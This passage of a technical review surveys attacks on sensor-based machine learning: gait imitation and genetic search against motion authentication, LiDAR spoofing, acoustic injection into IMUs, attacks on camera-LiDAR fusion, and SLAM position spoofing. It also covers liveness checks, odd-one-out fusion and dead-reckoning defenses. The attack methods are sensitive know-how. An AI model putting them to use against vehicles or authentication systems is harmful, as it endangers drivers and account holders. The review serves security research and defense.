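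In Mjaaland and colleagues' study, some people imitating a target's walk looked almost exactly like the target, but their sensor readings were very different. Feedback based on the readings helped them more than video did. Kumar and colleagues therefore tried to reproduce the readings, whatever the walk looked like. Their imitator walked on a treadmill, and after each attempt the researchers compared the readings with a recording of the target. The imitator then adjusted speed, step length, step width or thigh lift. A real attacker would have to steal such a recording, for example through a phone app, which can read the motion sensors without asking the user.

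One imitator copied 18 people in turn. Across six types of classifier and 15 combinations of sensors, the average false acceptance rate rose from 4 to 26 percent. The systems accepted 61 percent of the imitator's samples for one target and none for another. The imitator generally did better with targets of similar height and weight.

These rates apply to single ten-second windows. Kumar and colleagues mention a car that unlocks only after five matching windows in a row. If the windows were independent, an imitator accepted in 61 percent of windows would unlock the car in about 8 percent of attempts, and one accepted in 26 percent would unlock it about once in 800 attempts. The true chances are probably higher because neighboring windows overlap and contain similar steps.

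Kumar, Isik and Mohan (2023), in *Dictionary Attack on IMU-based Gait Authentication*, looked for a way to avoid training an imitator for each target. They made 178 recordings of nine people of different builds, who each walked on a treadmill in up to 21 ways. An attacker would find the recording closest to the target's walk and ask the person who made it to walk that way again. Kumar and colleagues tried all the recordings against systems trained for 55 users. With the most successful recordings, the average false acceptance rate was 59 percent, compared with 6 percent for ordinary impostors.

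The increase from 6 to 59 percent is partly due to how the recordings were chosen, because the 6 percent is an average over all the ordinary impostors and the 59 percent comes from the best of 178 recordings. A fairer comparison would use the most successful ordinary impostor for each user. A real attacker would also have to guess which recording would work, and nobody repeated a chosen walk in front of a working system. In its review of related work, the paper gives the false acceptance rate after the attack as 32 to 40 percent, but those figures match its averages of the false acceptance and false rejection rates.

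Vulnerability again varied between users. On the systems that combined several sensors, the attack had no effect for 18 of the 55 users, but the false acceptance rate was at least 50 percent for the others. Unlike in the 2020 experiment, a similar build gave imitators no clear advantage.

| Experiment | Users in the study | Imitators | Error before | Error with imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
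| Gafurov and colleagues, 2007 | 100 | Untrained, similar build | 13% | 13% |
| Mjaaland and colleagues, 2011 | 50 | Seven, trained for hours or weeks | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Muaaz and Mayrhofer, 2017 | 35 | Five, trained in mime | 13% | 13% |
| Kumar and colleagues, 2020 | 18 | One, with treadmill and feedback | 4% | 26% |
| Kumar and colleagues, 2023 | 55 | Nine, best of 178 recorded walks | 6% | 59% |

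The last two rows give false acceptance rates and the others give the average error rates listed in the 2020 review, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

### Synthetic recordings

An outsider who can submit data directly does not have to walk. Garcia-Ceja, Morin and colleagues (2020), in *A Genetic Attack Against Machine Learning Classifiers to Steal Biometric Actigraphy Profiles*, attacked a classifier that identifies people by their daily routine. The data came from 55 people who wore a wrist device that records how much they move, a method called actigraphy. For each day, the classifier received the average activity in each of the 24 hours and scored how likely the day was to belong to each person.

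The attacker knows the data format but not the type of classifier. A genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, starts by submitting 50 random profiles. It favors those with the highest scores for the target, combines and randomly alters them to produce the next 50, and repeats this until the score stops improving. This took 1,019 rounds on average, or about 51,000 queries and two minutes per target.

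The attack succeeded for 52 of the 55 people, or 94.5 percent. A smaller version with about 8,400 queries succeeded for 76.3 percent. An attempt counted as successful if the classifier picked the target with a score of at least 0.20. This threshold is well above the 0.018 expected from guessing but low for a login system. The classifier was also weak, correctly identifying only 63 percent of genuine days.

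The search works because the scores show which failed profiles came closest. When Garcia-Ceja and colleagues hid the scores, the attack succeeded for only one person (1.8 percent), no better than guessing. Limiting the number of queries would also hinder the attack. If a service accepted one profile a day, 51,000 queries would take about 140 years. The attack is therefore realistic mainly when the attacker has a copy of the model or can query it freely. Profiles made for one classifier sometimes worked on others trained on the same data, with success rates from 96 percent on a nearest-neighbor classifier to 2 percent on a support vector machine.

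Attackers can also start from real recordings. *GaitSpoofNet* (Mohamed, Salah et al., 2026) describes a 2021 attack that used clustering to find single gait cycles that could get past six authentication models.

Diffusion models have since made realistic motion data easier to generate. In *Diffusion-Driven Inertial Generated Data for Smartphone Location Classification* (2025), classifiers performed about as well on generated accelerometer data as on real data. Developers mainly want such data for training, but *CLIP-guided Diffusion Model for Backdoor Generation in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) shows how an attacker could use the generator to plant a backdoor. *Challenges and Limitations of Generative AI in Synthesizing Wearable Sensor Data* (2025) reports that combining several kinds of signal remains difficult. Data that resembles human movement in general may also fail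 to pass as a specific person's.

In the strongest recent result on passing as human, *ActReal* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors accepted generated touch and motion data as human 77.5 percent of the time on average when the attacker controlled the phone's system software.

The false data may come from the phone's owner. *WhiteLie* (Yadav, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) presents a privacy tool that gives apps false sensor values on an ordinary Android phone, and lists bypassing motion-based authentication among its uses. A wearer who wanted to cheat could use such a tool to fake movement without shaking the phone.

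### Detecting staged and generated movement

Perturbation size matters little in these attacks, because shaking a phone doesn't alter an existing recording and the genetic attack starts from random numbers. A classifier that withstands every change of up to 0.1 per sensor reading may still label a shaken phone as walking.

Detectors for signal injection do not help much either. They look for mismatches between a sensor's readings and its real movement, but shaking a tracker or imitating a walk produces no mismatch. A synthetic recording never passes through the sensor. Cryptographic signatures from the sensor could expose a synthetic recording, but they would also authenticate the readings from a shaken tracker.

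A liveness check tests whether a living person produced the data. In *A-Live*, Gharib, Burns and Zizi (2026) look for tiny involuntary muscle movements in the readings, which other software usually filters out as noise. The three work for Aerendir, which developed the check. They tested it with real users, automated attacks on 101 phone and tablet models, and a robot that imitated human motion, and report an accuracy above 99.5 percent. If the check accepted 0.5 percent of non-human attempts, an attacker who automated a thousand attempts would succeed about five times.

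The liveness check shows that a human is present, but not which one. It might catch a phone in a clothes dryer, a trick that Saeb and colleagues did not test. But a person shaking a tracker, a friend wearing it and an imitator trained on a treadmill are all live humans. A replayed recording of a real person would also contain the muscle movements. Mohamed and colleagues mention a protocol called Pistis that combines gait recognition with a liveness check, so an attacker has to pass both.

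Adding a second sensor helps only if it is hard for an attacker to deceive both at once. In the 2020 treadmill experiment, the average false acceptance rate under attack was 24 percent both with the accelerometer alone and with all four of the phone's motion and orientation sensors. All four move with the same leg, so one imitated walk affects them together. Kumar and colleagues suggest combining a phone with a watch or a ring, so that an imitator would also have to match the movement of the arm or hand, but they did not test this. Combining devices would do little against a wearer who gives both to the same friend.

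Choosing different features might also make imitation harder. *Walk-Unlock* (2016) proposes using only weakly correlated features, so that an imitator who corrects one does not automatically correct the others.

Unpredictable requests work best against recordings made in advance, because an old recording will not contain the right response when an app asks the user to turn the phone or change pace at a random moment. Gharib and colleagues describe a version for face recognition that asks the user to make certain movements and compares the face's motion in the camera image with the phone's motion readings. They note that such requests annoy users and that attackers can sometimes answer them with replayed video or mechanical help. A human imitator can do what the app asks, and software that generates motion quickly enough might do so too. For a fitness program, the request could include a fingerprint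 or face scan, but that would confirm only who had the device at that moment, not who had worn it all day.

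## From a computed perturbation to a physical signal

A computed perturbation is a list of changes to the values in sensor data. An attacker outside the device cannot edit those values directly. The attacker can only choose a light pulse, a tone, an object or a movement, which the sensor and its software convert into data. Whether an experiment on recorded data predicts an attack on real hardware depends on which values the attacker can produce this way.

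### The reachable set

Let the classifier receive

x = F(S(u, a)),

where u is the scene or movement, a is the attacker's physical action, S is the sensor, and F is the software that turns readings into the classifier's input. Without an attack, a = 0 and the input is x₀ = F(S(u, 0)). If A contains every action available to the attacker, the reachable set is

R(u) = {F(S(u, a)) : a ∈ A}.

Most feature-level tests use a different set, the ball of all inputs within a distance ε of x₀. The two sets overlap, but neither necessarily contains the other. No laser pulse can move a LiDAR point a millimeter sideways, off its beam, even though the resulting input would be inside almost any ball. Attackers have used real lasers to delete every point on a car, which produces an input far outside the ball.

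The set of signals an attacker can produce depends on the sensor and the attacker's equipment, not on the classifier. Nagata and colleagues note that their attack on localization assumes a known scan pattern, so it may have little effect on a LiDAR that randomizes its timing, even if the software is the same. Better equipment also enlarges the set. In 2019, Cao and colleagues could reliably inject about 60 points. Sato and colleagues later injected more than 6,000 on the same LiDAR model, and warned that defenses that assume an attacker cannot imitate a real car could stop working.

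Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, described a similar relation for software. Their attacker alters a malicious Android app so that a classifier labels it harmless. The classifier receives a list of the app's features, such as the permissions it requests, and the attacker needs a working app whose features get that label. A valid alteration has to meet four conditions: the attacker can make it, the app still works as before, the app looks plausible to a person who inspects it, and routine processing does not undo the alteration.

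These conditions carry over to sensors with some changes. A laser can add light but not remove it. The attack must leave the real situation unchanged, so the pedestrian is still on the road. Whether the readings look plausible to a person matters less, because people seldom see them. Signal processing matters a great deal, since a low-pass filter may remove a false vibration before it reaches the classifier.

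An alteration also tends to have by-products, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. An attacker who adds a function call to an app must also add the code that supports it. On the VLP-32c LiDAR, every false point comes with a second one at the same distance. An attacker who tries to add the perturbation δ to x₀ therefore produces x₀ + δ + η, where the side effects η may help or hinder the attack.

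Two theorems in the paper relate feature-level attacks to real ones. Let Ω be the limits that the real-world conditions place on the features. A real attack can exist only if some perturbation within Ω causes the chosen error. Finding such a perturbation does not by itself guarantee a real attack, because the features may not express every real-world condition. It does guarantee one if the attacker can also carry out every perturbation that Ω allows. An attacker whose malicious software can overwrite every sensor reading can do this, but one using a loudspeaker cannot.

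If a defender proves that no perturbation within Ω works, the first theorem rules out a real attack. A failed search within a ball of radius ε is much weaker evidence, because Ω may include inputs outside the ball.

### Placing a LiDAR point

Suppose a search on recorded data finds that moving some of a car's points 1 centimeter closer to the LiDAR hides the car. Since a timing change of one nanosecond moves a false point by 15 centimeters, a 1-centimeter shift requires timing control of about 67 picoseconds.

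Sato and colleagues measured placement errors on the VLP-16 of about 10 centimeters within a scan and 35 centimeters between scans, which correspond to timing errors of 0.7 and 2.3 nanoseconds. If the error within a scan is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters, a point lands within 1 centimeter of its target about 8 percent of the time, even ignoring the shift between scans. If the errors are also independent, ten points all land that close about once in 100 billion scans.

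The directions in which a false point can be moved are also limited. A delay of a few nanoseconds moves the point along its beam, while a much longer delay puts it on another beam because the LiDAR has since turned to a new direction. Cao and colleagues built this limit into their search, which adjusted only the direction, distance and height of the whole pattern of 60 false points, rather than all 180 of their coordinates.

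An attacker does not need such precision to remove a whole sector. High-frequency pulses move each point to a random distance or out of range. The attacker cannot predict the resulting point cloud, which changes with every scan, but almost none of the possible results contain a recognizable car. The points may move by tens of meters, so a test limited to shifts of a few centimeters does not cover this attack.

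The ATLAS benchmark draws its test inputs from an estimate of the reachable set. Zhang and colleagues assign each false point to one of about 170,000 beam directions, so that nearer surfaces hide farther ones. In the removal tests, the simulated laser fires or fails at random in each scan, with a probability that depends on the distance to the target and comes from road tests.

The benchmark's rule that nearer surfaces hide farther ones does not hold for all real hardware. A LiDAR that keeps only the strongest echo can report a false point behind a real surface if the false pulse is strong enough. The benchmark therefore excludes some inputs that an attacker could produce.

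### Playing a tone to an activity classifier

A typical activity classifier takes 128 samples on each of the six IMU channels. Together they make 768 numbers, and FGSM or PGD can change each one separately. A steady tone gives the attacker only an amplitude A, a frequency and a phase φ to choose. On channel j, the false part of reading k is

gⱼ · A · cos(2πfk/Fₛ + φ + ψⱼ).

Here Fₛ is the sampling rate and f is the frequency at which the tone appears after sampling. The channel's sensitivity gⱼ and phase shift ψⱼ depend on the sensor and the loudspeaker's position. The attacker's choices cover a three-dimensional surface in a 768-dimensional space. Since accelerometers and gyroscopes usually resonate at different frequencies, one tone will probably leave half the channels unchanged.

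A tone poorly approximates a typical computed perturbation. FGSM raises or lowers each reading by the same amount. If the increases and decreases follow no regular pattern, their energy spreads over the 64 or so frequencies that 128 samples can distinguish, and the best-fitting tone captures only about 7 percent of the energy on one channel. But the tone can be much larger than the computed perturbation. Trippel and colleagues measured false accelerations of up to 7.9 g, and a classifier that withstands changes of 0.1 g might not withstand those.

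Even the frequency is hard to control. If the sensor takes 50 readings per second without effective filtering, a tone of 2,902 hertz appears as a vibration of 2 hertz, roughly the rhythm of walking, because it is 2 hertz above 58 times the sampling rate. If the true sampling rate is 0.1 percent higher, 58 times that rate is 2,902.9 hertz, and the tone appears at about 0.9 hertz. The classifier then receives 2.3 cycles per window instead of 5.1.

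Sampling rates vary more than this in real phones. Gao and colleagues measured a range of 0.3 readings per second, which becomes about 17 hertz when multiplied by 58. That is most of the 25-hertz band that such a sensor can represent, so an attacker who cannot measure the sampling rate during the attack has little control over the frequency of the false vibration.

Turning up the volume changes the perturbation's shape as well as its size. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe how amplifiers distort a strong signal. If the output contains a small term proportional to the square of the input, a wave of height v adds a constant offset proportional to v². Doubling v then doubles the wave but quadruples the offset.

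Their survey separates coarse attacks, which only disrupt a measurement, from fine ones, which make a chosen waveform appear. A steady tone is a coarse attack. By varying the loudness, an attacker can produce a waveform on one axis of a stationary accelerometer, and several loudspeakers give some control over direction. The reachable set of a well-equipped attacker therefore has many more than three dimensions, but still far fewer than 768.

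### From feature-level robustness to physical robustness

A developer might argue that a classifier is safe from physical attacks because it is robust to small perturbations. This conclusion follows only if the classifier correctly labels every input within ε of x₀, every physical attack produces an input within ε of x₀, and the system acts safely whenever the label is correct.

Tests usually show only that a particular search found no misclassified input in the ball, and a better search may find one. On Kurniawan's activity classifier, FGSM produced the chosen label in 6 percent of attempts and PGD in 88.6 percent. A mathematical proof, known as certified robustness, would establish that the classifier labels every input in the ball correctly. But in *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that the available proofs covered only small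 digital changes to two-dimensional images, and they listed sensor attacks as an open problem.

The weakest premise is that every physical attack stays within ε. LiDAR removal violates it, and image classifiers illustrate the risk of relying on it. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested classifiers trained to resist small changes spread over a whole image. The attacks put patterned eyeglass frames on faces and stickers on stop signs, which change a small part of the image by a large amount.

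The eyeglass frames covered 6.5 percent of the pixels. Under strong attacks, the most robust face classifier was right less than 40 percent of the time, and its accuracy on normal faces had already fallen by about 20 percentage points. A defense that adds random noise to the image was less than 20 percent accurate on faces but slightly over 60 percent accurate on stop signs. All these classifiers resisted small, spread-out changes much better. When Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik trained classifiers on images with an adversarial rectangle pasted in, the classifiers became much more resistant to the eyeglasses and stickers. They simulated the attacks on digital images, so the results don't account for errors in printing or placement.

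Training on unrealistic attacks can still protect against realistic ones when the two are similar. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on perturbations that ignore real-world limits and tested them against attacks that respect those limits. The training protected a detector of botnet traffic well, helped a little with text, and hardly helped with malware. Adding more unrealistic examples did not change this.

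Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the results to the direction and size of the changes. In the botnet data, realistic and unrealistic attacks changed inputs in similar directions and by similar amounts. In the malware data, the realistic attacks changed inputs in different directions and by much more. Developers have a strong reason to hope the two kinds of attack are similar, because a realistic example took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long to compute as an unrealistic one.

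The study did not include depth or motion sensors, but its measure of direction, cosine similarity, also applies to the tone. It is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. A tone that captures 7 percent of a perturbation's energy has a similarity of about 0.27 with that perturbation, so there is little reason to expect that training on one would protect against the other.

The last premise, that correct labels keep the system safe, is false when the attack does not depend on changing the label. The first drone that Son and colleagues attacked crashed because of its gyroscope readings, and no classifier was involved. In the Banshee attack, the tracking software correctly detected both people but still followed the wrong one.

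A classifier that makes mistakes after tiny computed changes may still be safe from a loudspeaker, because sound may be unable to produce those changes. A weakness found at the feature level is a physical weakness only if a physical signal can produce the harmful input.

### Uses of feature-level tests

Feature-level tests can show which inputs need protection. Kurniawan and colleagues found in tests that an activity classifier relied mainly on the ankle sensor to recognize walking. Cao and colleagues found by analysis that one false point in an empty grid cell sets six of the cell's features. An engineer can then check whether a physical signal could affect those inputs.

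These tests apply directly to an attacker on the data path, because software that controls one device can write any value to that device's channels and nothing to the others. If a test attack succeeds with small changes to only those channels, the attacker can succeed too. A failed test is less informative, because the attacker could also make larger changes.

A proof of feature-level robustness also proves physical robustness when every change an attacker can physically cause falls within the proven bound. In Trippel and colleagues' tests, sound shifted the readings of two resonating automotive accelerometers by at most 0.15 g. If a classifier provably keeps its label when any acceleration reading changes by up to 0.15 g, no sound that stays within that limit can change the label. The guarantee no longer holds if a louder source shifts a reading by more than 0.15 g.

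Such a proof has to start from a measured limit on the physical effect. For example, moderate radio interference shifted LiDAR distances by up to about 10 centimeters, but stronger interference made points disappear, and a limit on distance errors doesn't cover missing points. The proof also has to include the feature computation F, because a small change in the readings can change the features a lot.

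### Searching among feasible inputs

A more realistic test restricts the search to inputs that the attacker could produce. One way is to search over physical actions:

minimize L(F(S(u, a)), t) over a ∈ A,

where L measures how far the classifier is from giving the attacker's chosen answer t. If the model of the sensor is right, every candidate is reachable. Cao and colleagues' three numbers for a pattern of false points and He and colleagues' four numbers for a pair of lens scratches are examples.

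Such a search can succeed where guessing fails, as it did against Apollo. But Cao and colleagues recorded the false points indoors and merged them with road scans on a computer, so their success rate of about 75 percent depends on how well the merging simulates a LiDAR outdoors.

When nobody has a usable model of the sensor, a tester can instead write down rules that valid inputs obey. In Ahmad and Khan's image of an IMU window, for example, all copies of a signal must be equal. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, look for the smallest change that fools the classifier and keeps the rules:

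minimize ½‖δ‖₂² subject to g(x + δ) ≤ b and y·f(x + δ) < 0.

The function g and the limits b express the rules. The true label y is +1 or −1, and the sign of f gives the classifier's answer. The algorithm turns each condition into a penalty. It adjusts δ to reduce the total penalty, raises the penalties for conditions that δ still violates, and repeats.

The table compares this method with PGD on five datasets, with the same limit on the size of the change for both. An attempt counts as successful only if the classifier mislabels the altered input and that input obeys the rules.

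| Data | PGD | Constrained method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loan applications | 0.0% | 45.2% |
| Network traffic | 2.2% | 83.8% |
| Medical device traffic | 12.6% | 97.8% |
| Water treatment plant | 32.8% | 91.2% |
| Water distribution network | 1.0% | 25.6% |

PGD does not enforce the rules, so its low scores do not mean that the classifiers are safe. On the water treatment data, an older genetic search that enforces the rules came close to the new method's results and matched them with more computation. The new method's advantage over PGD therefore comes mostly from limiting the search to inputs that follow the rules.

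The rules for the two water systems only loosely approximate physical constraints. Nishad and colleagues found a weighted sum of the readings that stays near zero in normal operation, and required altered readings to keep it below its average plus one standard deviation. This single inequality limits the sum in only one direction. If the sums follow a normal distribution, about 16 percent of genuine readings also break the rule. The 91.2 percent shows that an attack can satisfy the rule, but not that anyone could cause those readings by acting on the plant.

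The method also assumes that the attacker knows the reading before changing it, but an attacker with a loudspeaker usually has to act before knowing the reading. A universal perturbation, which applies one fixed change to every input, fits that situation better. Under the same rules, it succeeded on 49.6 percent of new readings from the water treatment plant and 12.2 percent from the distribution network.

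### Averaging over physical variation

A feasible perturbation can still fail if distance, angle, timing or noise differs from what the attacker expected. Attackers allow for this by choosing the action that works best on average over many simulated conditions:

minimize (1/K) · Σₖ L(F(S(uₖ, a, nₖ)), t) over a ∈ A.

Each of the K conditions has its own scene uₖ and noise nₖ. This method is often called expectation over transformation.

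Averaging favors robust changes over small ones. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes an early experiment in which Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images and photographed the prints. The iterative attacks, which are stronger on a computer, lost more of their effect, and the researchers suspected that this was because printing and photography destroy subtle changes more easily. A ranking of attacks tested on recorded data may therefore not hold for real sensors.

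In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), Eykholt and colleagues designed stickers for road signs that worked over widely varying distances and angles, both in the laboratory and from a moving car. They concluded that defenders should not rely on physical noise for protection.

The simulated variation has to match the variation in the physical signal. Sato and colleagues criticize earlier LiDAR studies for relying on intuition when they added vertical and horizontal errors to false points, because mistimed pulses move points along the beam. Using the wrong kind of error significantly changed the results on object detectors.

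Cao and colleagues tested robustness after the search instead of building it in. When they applied the same adjustment to five new recordings of the false points, 82 to 90 percent of the attacks still worked. With 60 points, a successful pattern also worked, on average, in more than 75 percent of the next 15 scans, which cover about 1.5 seconds of driving.

For a tone, averaging shows how much an attacker loses by not controlling the phase. For a small perturbation δ, the classifier's loss changes by approximately

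∇L·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where the gradient ∇L gives the slope of the loss and the matrix H its curvature. If every phase is equally likely, each false reading is positive as often as negative, and the first term averages to zero. That term is the one FGSM exploits. What remains depends on the square of the amplitude, so the attacker needs a strong tone and an error that any strong vibration would cause. The Fitbit that counted steps during a plain tone fits this pattern.

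### From a wrong label to harm

Shen and colleagues describe two gaps that research on attacks against self-driving cars must bridge. The system-to-AI gap is between what an attacker can do in the world and changes to a model's input. The reachable set describes this gap. The AI-to-system gap is between a model's error and harm, such as a collision. Of the attacks and defenses in their survey of 53 papers, only 25.4 percent were tested at the level of the whole driving system. For camera-based object detection, the most studied component, the share was 7.4 percent.

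To show why this matters, they tested three published attacks that hide stop signs from a camera, including one by Eykholt and colleagues. The tests ran in a driving simulator at five speeds from 10 to 30 miles per hour, in three kinds of light and three kinds of weather. At 10 miles per hour, each attack hid the sign in all or nearly all of 50 consecutive video frames. But two of the attacks did not make the car run the stop sign in any condition, and the third did so only at 10 miles per hour.

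The detector had found the sign from farther away, and the tracking software kept it in memory after the detector lost it. The third attack hid the sign long enough for the tracker to drop it, but only at the lowest speed. In 20 physical drives with one of the attacks, detection results had an average correlation of 0.75 with those in the simulator, so the simulator reproduced the detector's behavior fairly well. The physical drives did not test whether a real car would have stopped.

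The same reasoning applies to LiDAR. Suppose a tracker drops an object after ten missed scans in a row, and an attack has a 90 percent chance of hiding the object in each scan, independently of the others. The probability that it hides the object throughout any given run of ten scans is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. At 99 percent per scan, this rises to about 90 percent, so a small difference in a detector test can have a large effect on the vehicle.

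Since that survey, Sato and colleagues have crossed both gaps with a laser, and Yahia and colleagues with mirrors, on real vehicles but only at low speed. Neither attack started from a computed perturbation. Both changed the scan so much that the attacker did not need to find a precise weakness in a model.

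## Comparing sensors to detect an attack

An attacker rarely controls every sensor on a vehicle, so false data from one should conflict with true data from the others. For example, a laser aimed at a LiDAR does not change what a nearby camera records, and a loudspeaker that disturbs a gyroscope does not move the points in a LiDAR scan. This is the usual argument for using sensor fusion as a defense. In the survey by Khan and colleagues, 16 of the 48 studies propose fusion as a countermeasure, usually without testing whether it would stop the attack.

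Comparing sensors protects against an attack only if the attack leaves some sensors unaffected and the software detects the conflict and then relies on the right sensor. When only two sensors are compared, it is hard to tell which one is right. Suppose the software detects objects separately in the camera image and the LiDAR scan. If it accepts any object that either sensor shows, an attacker can create a false object by fooling one sensor but must fool both to hide a real one. If it accepts only objects that both sensors show, the attacker must fool both to create a false object but only one to hide a real one. A majority vote among three sensors forces the attacker to fool two in either case, provided that no single attack affects two of them at once.

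Many fusion models extract features from each sensor's data, combine them, and pass the result to later layers without explicitly comparing the sensors. Ordinary training data contains few deliberate conflicts between sensors, so these models have little opportunity to learn how to handle them.

### One false input can outweigh two true ones

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, attacked models that take three inputs, altering one input at a time. One model used video frames, motion and sound to recognize kitchen activities in videos from head-mounted cameras. It had to name both the verb and the noun, such as "cut" and "onion", from 126 verbs and 331 nouns. Its accuracy was 30.2 percent on unaltered clips and fell to zero whichever input they attacked. They used ten steps of PGD, and changed the images by at most about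 3 percent of the pixel range.

Averaging the scores of three separate models did not help either, as accuracy fell from 27.6 percent to zero. Averaging limits the damage only if no model's scores can become extreme. If two models each score the right answer 5 points above a wrong one, and the attacked model scores the wrong one 20 points above the right one, the wrong answer has the higher average.

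The motion input in this experiment was optical flow, which describes how parts of the image move between frames. It contains no accelerometer or gyroscope readings, so the result is not direct evidence about inertial sensors. Optical flow also comes from the same video as the visual input, so a real attack on the camera could corrupt two of the three inputs.

On the KITTI driving data, Yang and colleagues combined a color image, a LiDAR depth map and a depth map calculated from stereo images. The average precision for cars fell from 93.5 to 14.3 when they attacked the color image, to 1.6 when they attacked the LiDAR map and to 3.6 when they attacked the stereo map.

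*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that camera-LiDAR detectors usually resisted attacks on one input better than detectors that used only that input. But training the models on such attacks often backfired, because training against attacks on one sensor could make a model more vulnerable to attacks on the other. Training on altered images also lowered one model's detection score on normal data from 0.361 to 0.200.

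A false input does more harm when the model relies on it heavily. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that combine a camera with radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves. Blurring or distorting the camera image severely degraded object detection and depth estimates, even though the radar data was intact. Altering the radar data had much less effect. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' dependence on detailed image features and partly to the models' filtering of sparse radar points. A model that relies little on radar is harmed little by false radar data, but it also can't use radar to correct a false camera image. Similarly, camera images did not help the camera-LiDAR detector in the ATLAS benchmark reject false cars.

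### Training a network to find the inconsistent input

Yang and colleagues' defense adds a small network that looks for the odd one out. For k inputs, it receives the features z₁ to zₖ and outputs k + 1 probabilities. The first k give the chance that an attacker has altered each input, and the last gives the chance that all are genuine. The model also has k + 1 ways of combining the features. Operation eᵢ leaves out input i, and eₖ₊₁ uses everything. The final features are the weighted sum

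z = Σᵢ oᵢ · eᵢ(z₁, …, zₖ),

where oᵢ is the probability from the odd-one-out network. If the network is confident that the sound is false, nearly all the weight goes to the combination without sound.

During training, Yang and colleagues repeatedly attacked the complete model, including the odd-one-out network. They adjusted only that network and the layers that combine the features, and kept the feature extractors fixed. The table shows the kitchen model's accuracy. The last column is for models that never receive the attacked input, so it shows roughly the accuracy that perfect detection would achieve.

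| Input attacked | Plain fusion | Odd-one-out fusion | Model without that input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.2% | 31.4% | – |
| Video frames | 0.0% | 16.8% | 21.9% |
| Optical flow | 0.0% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| Sound | 0.0% | 22.1% | 25.6% |

The defense depended on comparing the inputs. When Yang and colleagues replaced the odd-one-out network with one that guessed at random, accuracy under attack fell back to zero. Under attack, the defended model scored between 85.1 and 89.8 for cars on KITTI, compared with 90.6 on unaltered data.

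The odd-one-out network correctly identified the attacked input at least 93.5 percent of the time on KITTI and 73 to 89 percent of the time in the kitchen videos. It also wrongly reported an attack on about a third of the unaltered kitchen clips. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. An image and two depth maps of a street contain much of the same information, whereas the sound of a kitchen often reveals little about what the camera should show.

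The attacks in these tests were white-box and took the defense into account, which makes the results more convincing, but ten steps of PGD is a fairly short search, and a longer one might find changes that the network misses. The defense also needs at least three inputs, of which only one is false. On KITTI, both the color image and the stereo depth map come from cameras. If a bright light disrupted both, the accurate LiDAR map would disagree with them, and the model might discard it. Yang and colleagues did not test attacks on several inputs at once.

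### False data that agrees

An attacker who knows that the software compares sensors can try to make the false data consistent across them. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies, of which only seven covered attacks on sensor fusion. Three of the seven interfered with a single sensor, and the other four with two or more.

The frustum attack tampers with only the LiDAR and exploits the camera's poor measurement of distance. A box around a car in an image fixes the car's direction, but the car could be anywhere in a pyramid of space, called a frustum, that extends from the camera through the box. If an attacker adds LiDAR points inside the frustum at the wrong distance, the points still line up with a car in the image. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, reports that this attack worked on all eight detection systems tested in 2022, some of which used LiDAR alone while others combined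 it with a camera. Checking direction alone would not detect the attack, but a second, independent measurement of distance might.

A physical object can affect several sensors without synchronization. The same survey describes a 3D-printed object from 2021 that evaded detection by both camera and LiDAR, and a later one designed to fool camera, LiDAR and radar together. Many attacks on sensor fusion required white-box access to the model, but *Agent-OBJ* (2026) needs only the confidence scores that detectors return. It uses these scores to design objects that mislead both camera-only and camera-LiDAR detectors.

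In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) propose an attack with two coordinated devices, one to project an infrared picture for the camera to record and one to inject matching LiDAR points. They simulated the outcome by pasting a car or pedestrian into 400 KITTI images and adding a cluster of LiDAR points at the same location. The detector reported the false object 85.5 percent of the time.

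That figure does not show that the sensors had to agree, because the study did not test false points alone and its detector was built around PointPillars, which in its standard form uses only LiDAR. The physical attack would also be difficult, because the attacker would have to estimate how the camera and LiDAR are aligned and keep both signals in the right place as the car moves. Khan and colleagues note that car cameras have filters that block most infrared light, so an invisible projection would need much more power.

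### Checking a LiDAR position against motion sensors

A vehicle can also compare its LiDAR-based position estimate with the movement measured by its motion sensors. Many vehicles and robots use simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), which builds a map while estimating the vehicle's position in it. LiDAR-based SLAM looks for the movement that best aligns each new scan with earlier ones. It pairs nearby points from the scans and usually ignores pairs separated by more than a set distance.

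D-SLAMSpoof, by Nagata and colleagues, injects a false wall, either flat or corner-shaped, so that the false points all push the position estimate in the same direction. The attack also moves the wall toward or away from the vehicle. The software ignores the wall if it moves more than a set distance between scans, so the attack is most effective when the wall moves just under that limit. With a limit of 1 meter and ten scans per second, that means just under 10 meters per second. In simulation, the position error was largest at 9.8 meters per second, and halving the limit halved that speed.

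Nagata and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it caused a position error of at least 3 meters. They cite an earlier finding that an error of 0.29 meters can take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road. In simulations with three SLAM programs, 87.2 percent of attacks succeeded on average, compared with 22.8 percent for a wall that stayed still. In a physical test indoors with a VLP-16, the success rate was close to 100 percent for all three programs. This rate comes from running each program 100 times on the recorded data, not from 100 separate physical attacks.

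Two of the programs, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, already combine LiDAR with an IMU. The laser did not affect the IMU, so true motion data was available throughout, but the programs still accepted the false scans.

The team's defense, ISD-SLAM, makes the comparison explicit. It uses dead reckoning, which estimates position by adding up measured movements from a known starting point. The movements come from an IMU or from sensors that count wheel turns. The software calculates

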